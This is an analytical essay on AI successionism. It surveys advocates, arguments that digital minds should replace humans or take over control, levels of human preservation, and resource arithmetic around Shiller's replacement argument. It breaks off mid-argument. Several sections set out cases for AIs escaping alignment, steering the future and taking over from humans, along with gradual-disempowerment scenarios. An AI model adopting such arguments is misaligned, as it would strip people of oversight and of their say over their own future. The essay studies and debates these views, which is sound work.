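# Can views that favour AI succession be reconciled with futures that keep humanity?

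## Who favours AI succession, and what do they mean by it?

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligences (AIs) take over from humans as the beings that shape the future or populate it. A successionist thinks this would be good, not merely likely. Most AI companies instead try to build systems that act on human values. Successionists object that this aim is too modest or that it wrongs the machines. Critics reply that successionists are arguing for human extinction. That charge fits some successionists much better than others, because people use "succession" for several beliefs, some of which leave a good deal of room for humans.

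### The idea and its name

The idea predates the term "AI succession". In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow their parents. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". Parents expect their children to outlive them and do not consider this a catastrophe, so the comparison makes it easier to accept that machines might outlive humanity.

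The British philosopher Nick Land reached a bleaker version in the same period, one that does not describe humans and AIs as parents and children. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. According to that summary, Land thinks capitalism will produce an artificial superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task) and extinguish the human species along the way.

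Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts how Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. Page thought that people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. In 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, gave a talk titled "AI Succession". The word "successionism" is recent, and one 2026 essay credits it to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch.

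The term "successionist" has no settled meaning. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, applies it to any ideology that presents the replacement of humanity by AI as something other than a catastrophe. His definition includes people who merely accept the prospect. The narrower sense, which covers only people who favour succession, is more useful for asking what successionists want and whether they could get it by other means.

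### Control or existence, forecast or judgement

AIs could succeed humans in two ways. In succession in control, AIs make the decisions that steer the future, while humans may live on. In succession in existence, AIs replace humans and no humans remain. A person may forecast that either kind will happen, or judge that it should.

| | It will happen | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Succession in control** | AIs will end up steering the future | AIs ought to steer it, because they would do it better or have a right to |
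| **Succession in existence** | Humans will die out and AIs will carry on | A future of AIs alone would be better than one with humans in it |

If no humans remain, humans steer nothing, so replacement brings the loss of control with it. The reverse does not follow.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control comes in levels, so a group can lose it at one level and keep it at another. They also argue that AIs can disrupt human life badly enough for humans to lose control without the AIs gaining any. That would be a disaster but not succession, since nobody would have taken over. They cite three kinds of human disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: domination, in which AIs actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which AIs undermine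 people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to succession in control, though people could suffer it and still eat well, raise children and run their own towns.

Many people who are called successionists make only one of the four claims in the table. Musk has repeatedly made the forecast about control. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that in July 2026 he told *The Economist* that humans would lose meaningful control in about ten years. He compared the coming gap in intelligence with the one between humans and chimpanzees. He also put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and spoke of his "terror", which suggests that he does not favour the outcome he predicts. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity*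 (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expects an AI to rule humanity permanently. He hopes the AI will be benevolent, but he told her, "It's not my preferred outcome," and his greatest fear is that everyone might die.

Others favour giving AIs control but oppose human extinction. Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) describes *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AIs, which then build a utopia for them. This is a handoff, a deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AIs. Torres is hostile to the scenario, but even in this account humans survive and benefit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to lay out the same plan, defended it in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026. In the letter, he challenged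 Pinker to debate whether superintelligence might kill everyone, a danger that Alexander takes seriously and wants scientists to have time to avert. Some readers nonetheless concluded that he preferred human disempowerment.

Someone can also expect machines to outdo humans at everything without making any of the four claims. David Shapiro, who says he once held the successionist view, distinguishes between what machines could, will and should do in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He thinks they will surpass humans in practically every capability that matters. But he doubts they will replace humans, because people want to go on living and nobody will invest in a product meant to end them. He also sees no authority that could rule humanity unworthy of its place. His argument from incentives is weaker against a slow surrender in which each step is profitable, a possibility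 he raises but dismisses with little explanation.

### Four arguments for succession

Perhaps the most ambitious case for AI succession is that digital minds could have better lives than humans. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and might have experiences or interests of its own. Such minds might feel joys that no human brain can produce, and might need far less energy and matter to do so. Philosophers use the term "super-beneficiary" for a possible digital mind that gets much more well-being than a human from the same resources. If super-beneficiaries can exist, and if well-being is what makes a future good, then resources spent on humans would do more good if spent on super-beneficiaries. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and the best-known advocate of a "worthy successor" to humanity, makes a related point by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch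 that currently carries it, and he suggests that there may be a better torch. The argument depends on AIs having experiences, and nobody has established that any will.

The second case appeals to evolution. Life began with organisms that could hardly learn, went on to humans, who pass knowledge to one another, and may continue with machines that can redesign both their software and their hardware. Shapiro takes this sequence from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Moravec, Sutton, Verdon and Faggella have each concluded from a similar sequence that humans should accept the next step or help it along. Verdon, quoted in Vox, describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Anyone who makes this case needs to explain why a direction in history would give humans a duty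 to follow it.

A third case for AI succession is that humans suffer and inflict suffering on one another and on enormous numbers of animals. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists dwelling on the bad side of the human condition among the sources of successionist thought, because it makes replacement seem "less tragic, or even positive". Some philosophers hold a principled version of this view, in which preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. Someone with this suffering-focused view might count the disappearance of humans as a gain even if nothing happier took their place. The argument depends mostly on the case against humans, and AIs matter chiefly because they might suffer less or prevent more suffering.

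The last case is about fairness. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. If some AIs become moral patients, a world that keeps them permanently in the service of humans starts to resemble a caste society in which rank depends on biology rather than birth. Page makes this accusation with the word "speciesism", which classes a preference for one's own species as a prejudice akin to racism. The successionists whom Vox describes argue that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors, so it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. This argument is about who ranks above whom, so it bears more directly on whether humans should control AIs than on whether humans should continue to exist.

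### The view in 2025 and 2026

Samuel gives the fullest description of a gathering of successionists. In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape US government AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

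The guests also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the species and hope that some version of humanity continues. Others wanted descendants who leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of humans would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company went furthest and did not mind if no humans survived, because he thought the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs trained on human writing.

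Vox calls the view highly influential. Samuel's evidence is suggestive but weaker than that phrase implies. The organisers admitted her on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell how senior the laboratory staff were. Carson's presence also shows that attending did not imply agreement. The article also mentions the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who posted to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Both remarks show enthusiasm for rapid development, but neither expresses a wish for human extinction.

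The label spread in 2026. The statistician Olle Häggström published an article in his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, about those who welcome humanity's end. By October, Torres was citing the article and Samuel's report as signs that the label was spreading.

Musk gave the subject its largest audience so far in the same month, when he posted on X on 5 October that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed. Musk had earlier used the image to express a worry. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for what came next.

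Many readers took the new post to mean that Musk now favoured AI succession. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) paraphrased it as a wish for an AI that "tramples us all on its way to colonizing the universe". The magazine asked xAI whether successionism was company policy, and the company did not immediately respond. Torres reproduces similar reactions from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder account, saying that Musk now saw the outcome he had warned about as a possible success but was still concerned about safety.

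In the post, Musk named an achievement that he would count as success but did not say what would become of humans afterwards. His other statements point both ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded in February that Musk did not seem much concerned whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But later in October Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he could hardly imagine humans staying in control, and added, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, that he hoped AI would be nice to "us", which implies that people would still exist. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that, in an interview released on 1 December, he supported the growth of both biological and digital intelligence and suggested that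 humans could serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved fragile. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the same conversation, he sides with "Team Human" but allows that humans may be only the bootloader. These statements best fit the reading that Musk forecasts succession in control and welcomes the spread of digital minds, but whether he would accept succession in existence remains unclear.

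Nobody seems to know how many successionists there are, and no reliable count or survey has turned up. Mother Jones refers to a growing movement, and Shapiro to a chorus that is growing but still small, but neither gives a number.

### Torres's objection to the label

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term draws attention to the smaller part of the problem. AI successionists want to build new, autonomous minds that displace humans. Many other technologists dislike that prospect and want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks that this too would end the biological species, and that readers who hear only about AI successionism will believe the danger is confined to a fringe.

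Torres distinguishes two steps in the outlook. The first is to create or become a new posthuman species, and the second is to let it replace humanity. People who accept only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and those who accept both hold the replacement view. The examples in the article mostly illustrate the first step. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out.

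Torres gets from such examples to extinction by predicting that unenhanced humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes, so they would not last long. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the powerful will do, and someone can sincerely hold the coexistence view and be mistaken about that. Torres belonged to this milieu from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), and now campaigns against it. This inside knowledge lends more weight to Torres's description of the split than to the forecast, which would apply equally to AIs with no human ancestry.

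The objection does show that "human" is as ambiguous as "succession". Whether an uploaded person is a successor or a surviving human depends on how "human" is defined.

### A test for each argument

Each of the four arguments appeals to a value: happier lives, the continued growth of intelligence, less suffering, or fair treatment of AIs. For each value, we can ask whether a human-preserving future (one in which humans continue to exist) would provide it fully, almost fully, or not at all.

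Whether successionists can get what they want while humanity survives depends on what they value and how much humans keep. If humans keep the Earth while happy digital minds flourish across the galaxy, someone who wants such minds to exist gets everything they want. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible gets nearly everything, losing only the extra happiness AIs would have created on Earth. Someone who thinks every human makes the world worse, however content, gets nothing they want as long as humans remain. Letting everyone now alive live out their lives requires a successionist to give up very little, whereas giving humanity the final say over the whole future might require giving up nearly everything, so the same value can be compatible with one kind of human survival but not another.

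## What must a future contain to count as keeping humanity?

People who oppose AI succession agree that AIs should not wipe humans out, but they disagree about what else humans would need to keep. Some ask only that AIs let people live undisturbed on Earth, while others would count it as a defeat if humans lived in comfort but decided nothing. The usual reasons for wanting humans to continue support different answers.

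### Four levels of preservation

Most of what defenders of humanity ask for falls under one of four levels of preservation, and each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | What humans keep | What AIs could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Lifetimes** | Everyone now alive can live out their life | Inherit everything after the last person dies |
| **2. Generations** | People go on having children, and so do their descendants | Make all the large decisions, including those that affect humans |
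| **3. Self-government** | Humans govern a territory of their own, such as the Earth | Steer everything outside that territory |
| **4. Final say** | Humans can overrule any decision about the whole future | Advise humans and do whatever humans delegate to them |

Level 1 only postpones succession in existence. If people stopped having children tomorrow, everyone now alive could die of old age and the species would still be gone in little more than a century. Levels 2 and 3 rule out succession in existence but allow succession in control. Level 4 rules out both, and permits a handoff of decisions only if humans can take them back.

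Chakrabarti (2025) makes one of the most modest requests, in an open letter to future AIs that updates a 2023 version by Häggström and three others. He asks them to spare humanity and the ecological conditions that people need to survive, but he doesn't ask them to obey anyone. If they insist on destroying life on Earth, he asks them to make sure first that they can restore it. Because he is pleading with a much stronger party, these requests show the least he would settle for, not necessarily all he wants.

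Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, asks for far more. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he rejected any "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives all humans more agency. That is close to level 4, although Wang was writing about human society and did not say who should decide what happens in other galaxies.

### Why should there be future people?

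Level 1 needs little defence, because killing people wrongs them whether or not the species survives. Level 2 is harder to defend, because people who never exist cannot be wronged. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference between that future and extinction seems to be that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why this matters so much.

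Samuel Scheffler offers one explanation in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but all humans have become infertile. Scheffler expects that many people in either situation would lose interest in what they had been doing. Cancer research would seem pointless if a cure were unlikely to be found before the last patients died. Writing history or composing music might also lose its appeal, because people do these things as part of traditions that they expect others to carry on. If Scheffler is right, much of the value in the lives of people now alive depends on strangers who do not yet exist.

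Scheffler is guessing about how people would react, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied in the same book that pleasures such as music and friendship would still matter. Scheffler's argument also gives weaker support to level 2 where AIs could take up the work. A cancer researcher needs future patients with human bodies, but a mathematician might be satisfied with future AIs that understood her proofs and cared about them, roughly as in Moravec's picture of machines as children. For someone whose life's work is a constitution or an independence movement, human births are not enough, because that work continues only if humans still govern themselves, as they do at level 3.

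Another explanation starts from the worth of humanity itself. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humans survive. One is that the more happy lives there are, the better. This doesn't specially protect humans, since happy digital minds, if possible, would add to the total equally. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth having for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to sustain it. Someone who values a language wants it to have speakers in a hundred years but need not want as many speakers as possible. Humanity's final value supports level 2 in the same way, and a modest population on one planet might be enough.

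Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on this question, suggests that most people, when pressed, treat humanity more like a corporation, which exists independently of its members, than as simply all living humans. On that understanding, humans could go on breeding after humanity had ended, for instance if AIs kept them as contented animals without art, science or politics. Sustaining humanity might then require some of level 3 as well.

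A successionist can reply that if humanity is valuable because of its capacity for reasoning, morality and art, AIs with the same capacities might carry that value forward. To exclude such AIs as successors, a defender of keeping humanity has to value humans as the particular beings they are, not only for these capacities.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. On his account, people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains. They can also value it because of its special relation to them. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given rather than try to remake everything.

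A 2026 essay against successionism illustrates the attitude with a parable. Someone walking through a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that provide more greenness and more birds. The walker prefers the real forest but cannot list everything that is good about it. One reader objected that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and imagined a better replacement with redwood-sized trees, plenty of fruit and no mosquitoes. The reader would happily replace many ordinary forests with it, though not all of them. This is a fair reply to the parable but not to Cohen, who grants that the replacement may be better and still wants to keep the original.

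Cohen's bias has a limit. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, expresses the limit as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x has because it already exists. Replacement is justified only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose humanity is worth 100 and has an extra weight of 30. A successor worth 120 would not justify replacing humanity, but one worth 1,000 would. Bader notes that Cohen does not explain how to determine the extra weight. Without knowing the weight, nobody can tell whether the bias would protect humanity from being replaced by a civilisation of super-beneficiaries.

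Bader also shows that the bias can protect the wrong things. Suppose that people could build one of two successors, one worth 120 and the other 135. Only the better one clears the threshold of 130. If people build the worse one anyway, it too gains an extra weight of, say, 30 and now counts for 150, so the better one can no longer replace it. Applied to AI succession, Cohen's bias would protect AIs that should never have taken over.

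The argument is also of little use to defenders of humanity who believe that AIs will replace humans no matter what. Cohen extends the bias to future things that will exist whatever anyone does, so these AIs would have the same kind of claim as humanity. Bader points out that there would then be nothing to regret in the replacement, at least if both have the same extra weight.

Bader concludes that adding value to existing things is the wrong way to protect them, and finds it more promising to treat them as having a status that others must respect. Other philosophers have proposed different foundations:

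- **Attachment.** Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that losing the things to which people are attached is painful, and that this gives a reason to keep them. Nearly everyone is attached to humanity, but this reason would disappear along with the people who feel the attachment.
- **Effects on the thing itself.** Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours "object-affecting" conservatism, which is roughly the view that destruction matters because of what it does to the thing destroyed.
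- **History.** Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. AIs could not copy humanity's history, though they would soon have one of their own.

Cohen's argument supports level 2. It extends to level 3, because human self-government also already exists and is valuable. It gives weaker support to level 4, because humans do not govern other galaxies and so have no such rule to conserve. A conservative could answer that humans alone already decide where civilisation is heading, and that this position is worth keeping.

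### Taking the human side

Even an AI could see the point of keeping old and valuable things. Other defenders of humanity don't try to persuade outsiders and openly take the human side. The classic defence of doing so is *The Human Prejudice*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006). *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond 2018) explains that he rejected the charge that treating humans differently from other creatures is speciesism.

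Williams argues that humans do not need to believe they matter most to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. It is enough that they matter to one another. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without humans. If some humans agreed with the aliens on impartial grounds, Williams thought, the appropriate question would be which side they were on. Successionists face the same question if we replace the aliens with AIs.

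The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* contain the good objection that people can deny that humans are more important without adopting the viewpoint of the universe. They judge as humans, just as Williams does, and reach a different conclusion. Loyalty to a side also needs limits, since any group could use it to excuse mistreating outsiders. Given these objections, Williams's argument shows only that humans may resist benevolent managers as well as killers, which supports level 3. Humans might use the same reasoning to seek level 4, but it gives AIs no reason to grant that.

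The AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to a family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, but she objects to AI succession because she prefers her own kind. Likewise, she would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but she thinks most people would agree that everyone may prefer their own.

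One critic replied that a preference is not justified merely because it is innate, since biology also gives people an urge to hurt their opponents, which he works hard to suppress. He added that people can love beings who are not their kin, and that humans might create beings who deserve even more love than humans do. Panickssery does need more than biology to justify the preference, but most people who reflect on their love for their families endorse it, whereas few endorse cruelty. Loving beings who are not kin also doesn't require giving up kin, since parents who adopt a child do not agree to lose the children they already have.

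Panickssery's preference supports level 2, and perhaps more. She would rather see human descendants spread over the planets than see AIs do it faster and with greater total well-being. A reserve, in which humans keep one region while AIs use the rest, might therefore only partly satisfy her.

### The right to a territory

The work containing the forest parable turns this loyalty into a principle called "territoriality". Under this principle, people may protect themselves and their line, and keep their share of the universe, even if somebody proves that another use of it would be better. They do not have to justify their goals in objective terms. The advantage is that humans can keep their place without having to prove that they are more valuable than AIs.

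A commenter replied that AIs could claim the same right. If having a goal is reason enough to pursue it, an AI could try to take everything within its reach, and the staff of AI companies could go on building AI whatever anyone else thought. A rule against aggression might not prevent gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AIs replace them in the economy, culture and the state, because this could happen without anyone violating property rights. The commenter concluded that territoriality amounts to "might makes right" and leads to succession anyway.

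That conclusion follows if the right covers whatever its holder can seize. If it covers only a limited share, the principle works more like home ownership. A family may keep its house without proving that nobody else would make better use of it, but it has no claim to the rest of the street. On this reading, territoriality supports level 3 for humans and a similar claim for any AIs that have interests of their own. It cannot support level 4, because humans have no better claim to distant galaxies than AIs would. But the commenter's point about property still stands. If humans could sell their territory piece by piece, they might lose it without any aggression, so a lasting human territory would need limits on what its owners could give up.

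### Survival without self-determination

Teslo complains that even hopeful visions of the future leave humans too little. Many people she met in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Humans would then live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to this. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

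Her main example of a supporter is Scott Alexander. He seems to her to favour a handoff in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The case for this is stronger than Teslo allows. If the AI cared about humans and had far better judgement, people who overruled it would often end up with less of what they themselves wanted. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, which is a serious practical objection. But she and Alexander would probably still disagree if someone found a reliable test. People who value self-government only for its results could be content with level 2 under a good AI, while those who think that running one's own life matters even when someone wiser could run it better will want at least level 3.

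Different levels would address different parts of Teslo's complaint. At level 3, people could hold elections and make laws in their own territory while AIs decided what happened elsewhere. They would need level 4 to decide the direction of civilisation as a whole. No level guarantees that people will be useful to one another, since humans with the final say might still let machines do the work because it was cheaper.

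Humans might also lose the final say without anyone deciding to give it away. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives the speaker's own views and not the company's, describes a firm whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI assistance. Human managers only slow such a firm down, so they have a strong incentive to let the AIs run it. If the same thing happened throughout the economy, competition would end human primacy in commerce, and perhaps then in politics. The lecturer accepts that humans could benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard, but he does not consider this a positive vision. This suggests that for him, as for Teslo, prosperity at level 2 is not enough.

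### Do uploaded or enhanced descendants count?

All four levels refer to humans, but humans may change. Torres thinks the species would still end if people uploaded their minds to computers. Panickssery cares more about how our descendants come about than what they are made of. She accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation grows out of the one before and people endorse the changes, and she compares this to humans evolving from apes. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet, replacing the chimpanzees without being their descendants.

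This distinction leaves room for radical change. Panickssery says she might accept uploading her family and simulating their evolution at enormous speed, as long as the uploads were faithful and lived lives as real as ours. The simulation would have to include every generation in full, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means to grandchildren. She is unsure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but she leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on and endorse each step. She does not think anyone is likely to build AI this way.

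Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's conservatism provides no sweeping objection to enhancement. They think it may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features, though it may restrict how people should enhance themselves.

Endorsement at every step is weaker protection than it appears. Each generation would judge the next by standards that earlier changes had altered, so a long series of approved steps could lead to a result the first generation would have hated. People might also approve under pressure. A commenter on Panickssery's argument thought it plausible that most humans would eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse, in which case people like her could not have the children they wanted.

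Another commenter imagined someone who finds a future AI so compassionate and wise that he lets it continue as his descendant instead of having children. If everyone gradually made the same choice, humanity would end without coercion. This would be replacement by Panickssery's test, because the AI would not have grown out of a human line. Those who think people can pass on their culture without their genes might call it inheritance.

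The other arguments also differ on whether transformed humans would count as humanity. Any descendants who carried on the projects that people care about now would count under Scheffler's argument. They would count under Cohen's only if they were a continuation of existing humanity, much as a cathedral remains the same building after centuries of repairs.

Uploading also raises a problem at level 1, because an upload keeps someone alive only if that person survives the copying. If AIs uploaded everyone and then destroyed their bodies, the AIs could claim that everyone was still living out their life, and philosophers would disagree about whether the AIs had killed eight billion people.

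Defenders and successionists could leave much of this unsettled if people who wanted to remain as they are could do so and could have children like themselves. The future would then contain humans by anyone's definition, whether or not their transformed relatives also counted. The same condition distinguishes voluntary transformation, which some people propose as a compromise, from gradual replacement.

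## If better minds are possible, must humans make way for them?

People who remain human and have human children use land and energy that other beings could use. If digital minds could live far better lives on the same resources, every human birth might take the place of a happier being. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humans should therefore let such minds replace them. His argument depends on scarcity, which would largely disappear if AIs could leave the Earth.

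### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity to fall in love. Shiller also assumes that designers will find it comparatively easy to leave out the traits evolution gave people that make their lives go badly. People age, crave things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive, not to be happy.

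Shiller adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle: if a fairly small sacrifice would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if our choice changes who will exist. He derives this from the more familiar idea that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own. Most people think it wrong to heat the planet for profit, even though the people harmed would not have been born under a different policy.

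Shiller thinks that when a choice determines who will exist, it is hard to accept a duty not to harm future generations but deny any duty to benefit them. No particular person ends up better or worse off, so we can only compare how well off the possible populations would be. Any reason not to choose the worse-off population is then equally a reason to choose the better-off one. He also points out that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so hardly any would be permissible if benefits could not outweigh harms.

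The final premise is that resources are finite. The land, energy and raw materials that sustain humans could do more good sustaining artificial creatures instead. Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

Shiller does not mean that anyone should be killed. Everyone now alive could live out their life, as at level 1. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He does not want to bar anyone from having human children, and he allows that a right to reproductive freedom may permit it. He claims only that replacement is the decent thing for the species to do. But if even a few thousand people in each generation went on having human children, humanity would continue, and his argument would not entitle anyone to stop them.

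Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount was best. The second is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and adds that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, but concedes that a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

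That concession matters because such communities would keep humanity going at level 2. Shiller's reasoning therefore supports near-total replacement, in which AIs get almost everything, more clearly than total replacement, in which no humans remain.

### What would a reserve cost?

Shiller writes about the resources of one planet, but the Earth receives very little of what the Sun gives out. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the same radius as the planet, R, which is about 6,371 km. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, about 149.6 million km, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

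πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. AIs that collected all the rest of the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its daylight.

The share becomes far smaller if AIs can reach other stars. *If the stars were given out today*, an essay about hypothetically dividing the stars among people according to their wealth, estimates that there are 100 billion stars in the Milky Way and about 2 × 10²¹ in the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence. The table uses these figures and compares the results with two cases in which AIs stay on Earth.

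| What humans keep | What humans and AIs share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | The Sun's output | 4.5 in 10 billion |
| The solar system | The Milky Way | 1 in 100 billion |
| The solar system | The affectable universe | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |
| One-tenth of the Earth | The Earth | 1 in 10 |
| Half of the Earth | The Earth | 1 in 2 |

In the rows about other stars, every star counts equally. The Sun is brighter than most, so its share of the energy would be somewhat larger, but still tiny.

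Suppose that AIs get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If humans keep a share s of the resources, total well-being is a fraction 0.999s lower than it would be with AIs alone. If the ratio is a million, the fraction is 0.999999s. However superior the AIs are, the fraction lost is never greater than the share humans keep, provided that the humans' lives are worth living.

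AIs that needed rock and metal near the Sun, as well as light, would lose much more by sparing the Earth, which contains about half the mass of the solar system's rocky planets. This loss would be greatest early on, before the AIs had reached other stars. The figures also cover only the loss from leaving humans a reserve, which is enough for levels 2 and 3. At level 4, humans could veto what AIs did everywhere else, and the loss would depend on how humans used the veto.

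Shiller's principle applies only when we can greatly improve the future at little sacrifice to ourselves. If happy AIs already fill most of the universe, giving them the Earth too would hardly improve the future as a whole, and it would end humanity. A strict maximiser could object that the absolute amount of well-being matters, not the proportion. If the Earth can support eight billion humans, and AIs could have a thousand times as much well-being there, they would have as much as eight trillion humans. Keeping the Earth for humans would forgo the same amount of well-being whether or not AIs flourish in other galaxies. That objection is correct if every unit of well-being counts equally.

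### If AIs never leave the Earth

The argument is much stronger on a crowded planet. If humans keep half of the Earth's usable resources, they prevent nearly half of the well-being the planet could contain. Shiller observes that humans already farm much of the Earth's surface to feed themselves. A large human population might therefore prevent a great deal of well-being.

Even so, the argument mostly supports having fewer humans rather than none. If the Earth can support about eight billion people, a thousandth of its resources could support about eight million. Keeping that many would reduce the possible well-being by at most a thousandth, and they could preserve the species and many of its traditions. But most families and nations would have to shrink drastically, which would be a terrible loss to anyone who wants self-government at level 3 for the countries that exist now.

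AIs and humans might also compete less directly than these shares suggest. AIs would not need soil or rain, so they could use deserts that are of little value to farmers. It is also unclear why they would stay on Earth, since machines need no air or food and could leave more easily than humans. A treaty that kept them here for humanity's safety would also create the scarcity that makes replacing humans seem attractive.

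### Is a world without humans worse?

A reserve may need few resources, but it still seems wasteful if well-being is all that matters. The philosopher Frank Hong, who wants humanity to survive, took up this problem in 2024. He supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten would raise both total and average well-being. If each replacement makes the world better, we can repeat it until no humans are left.

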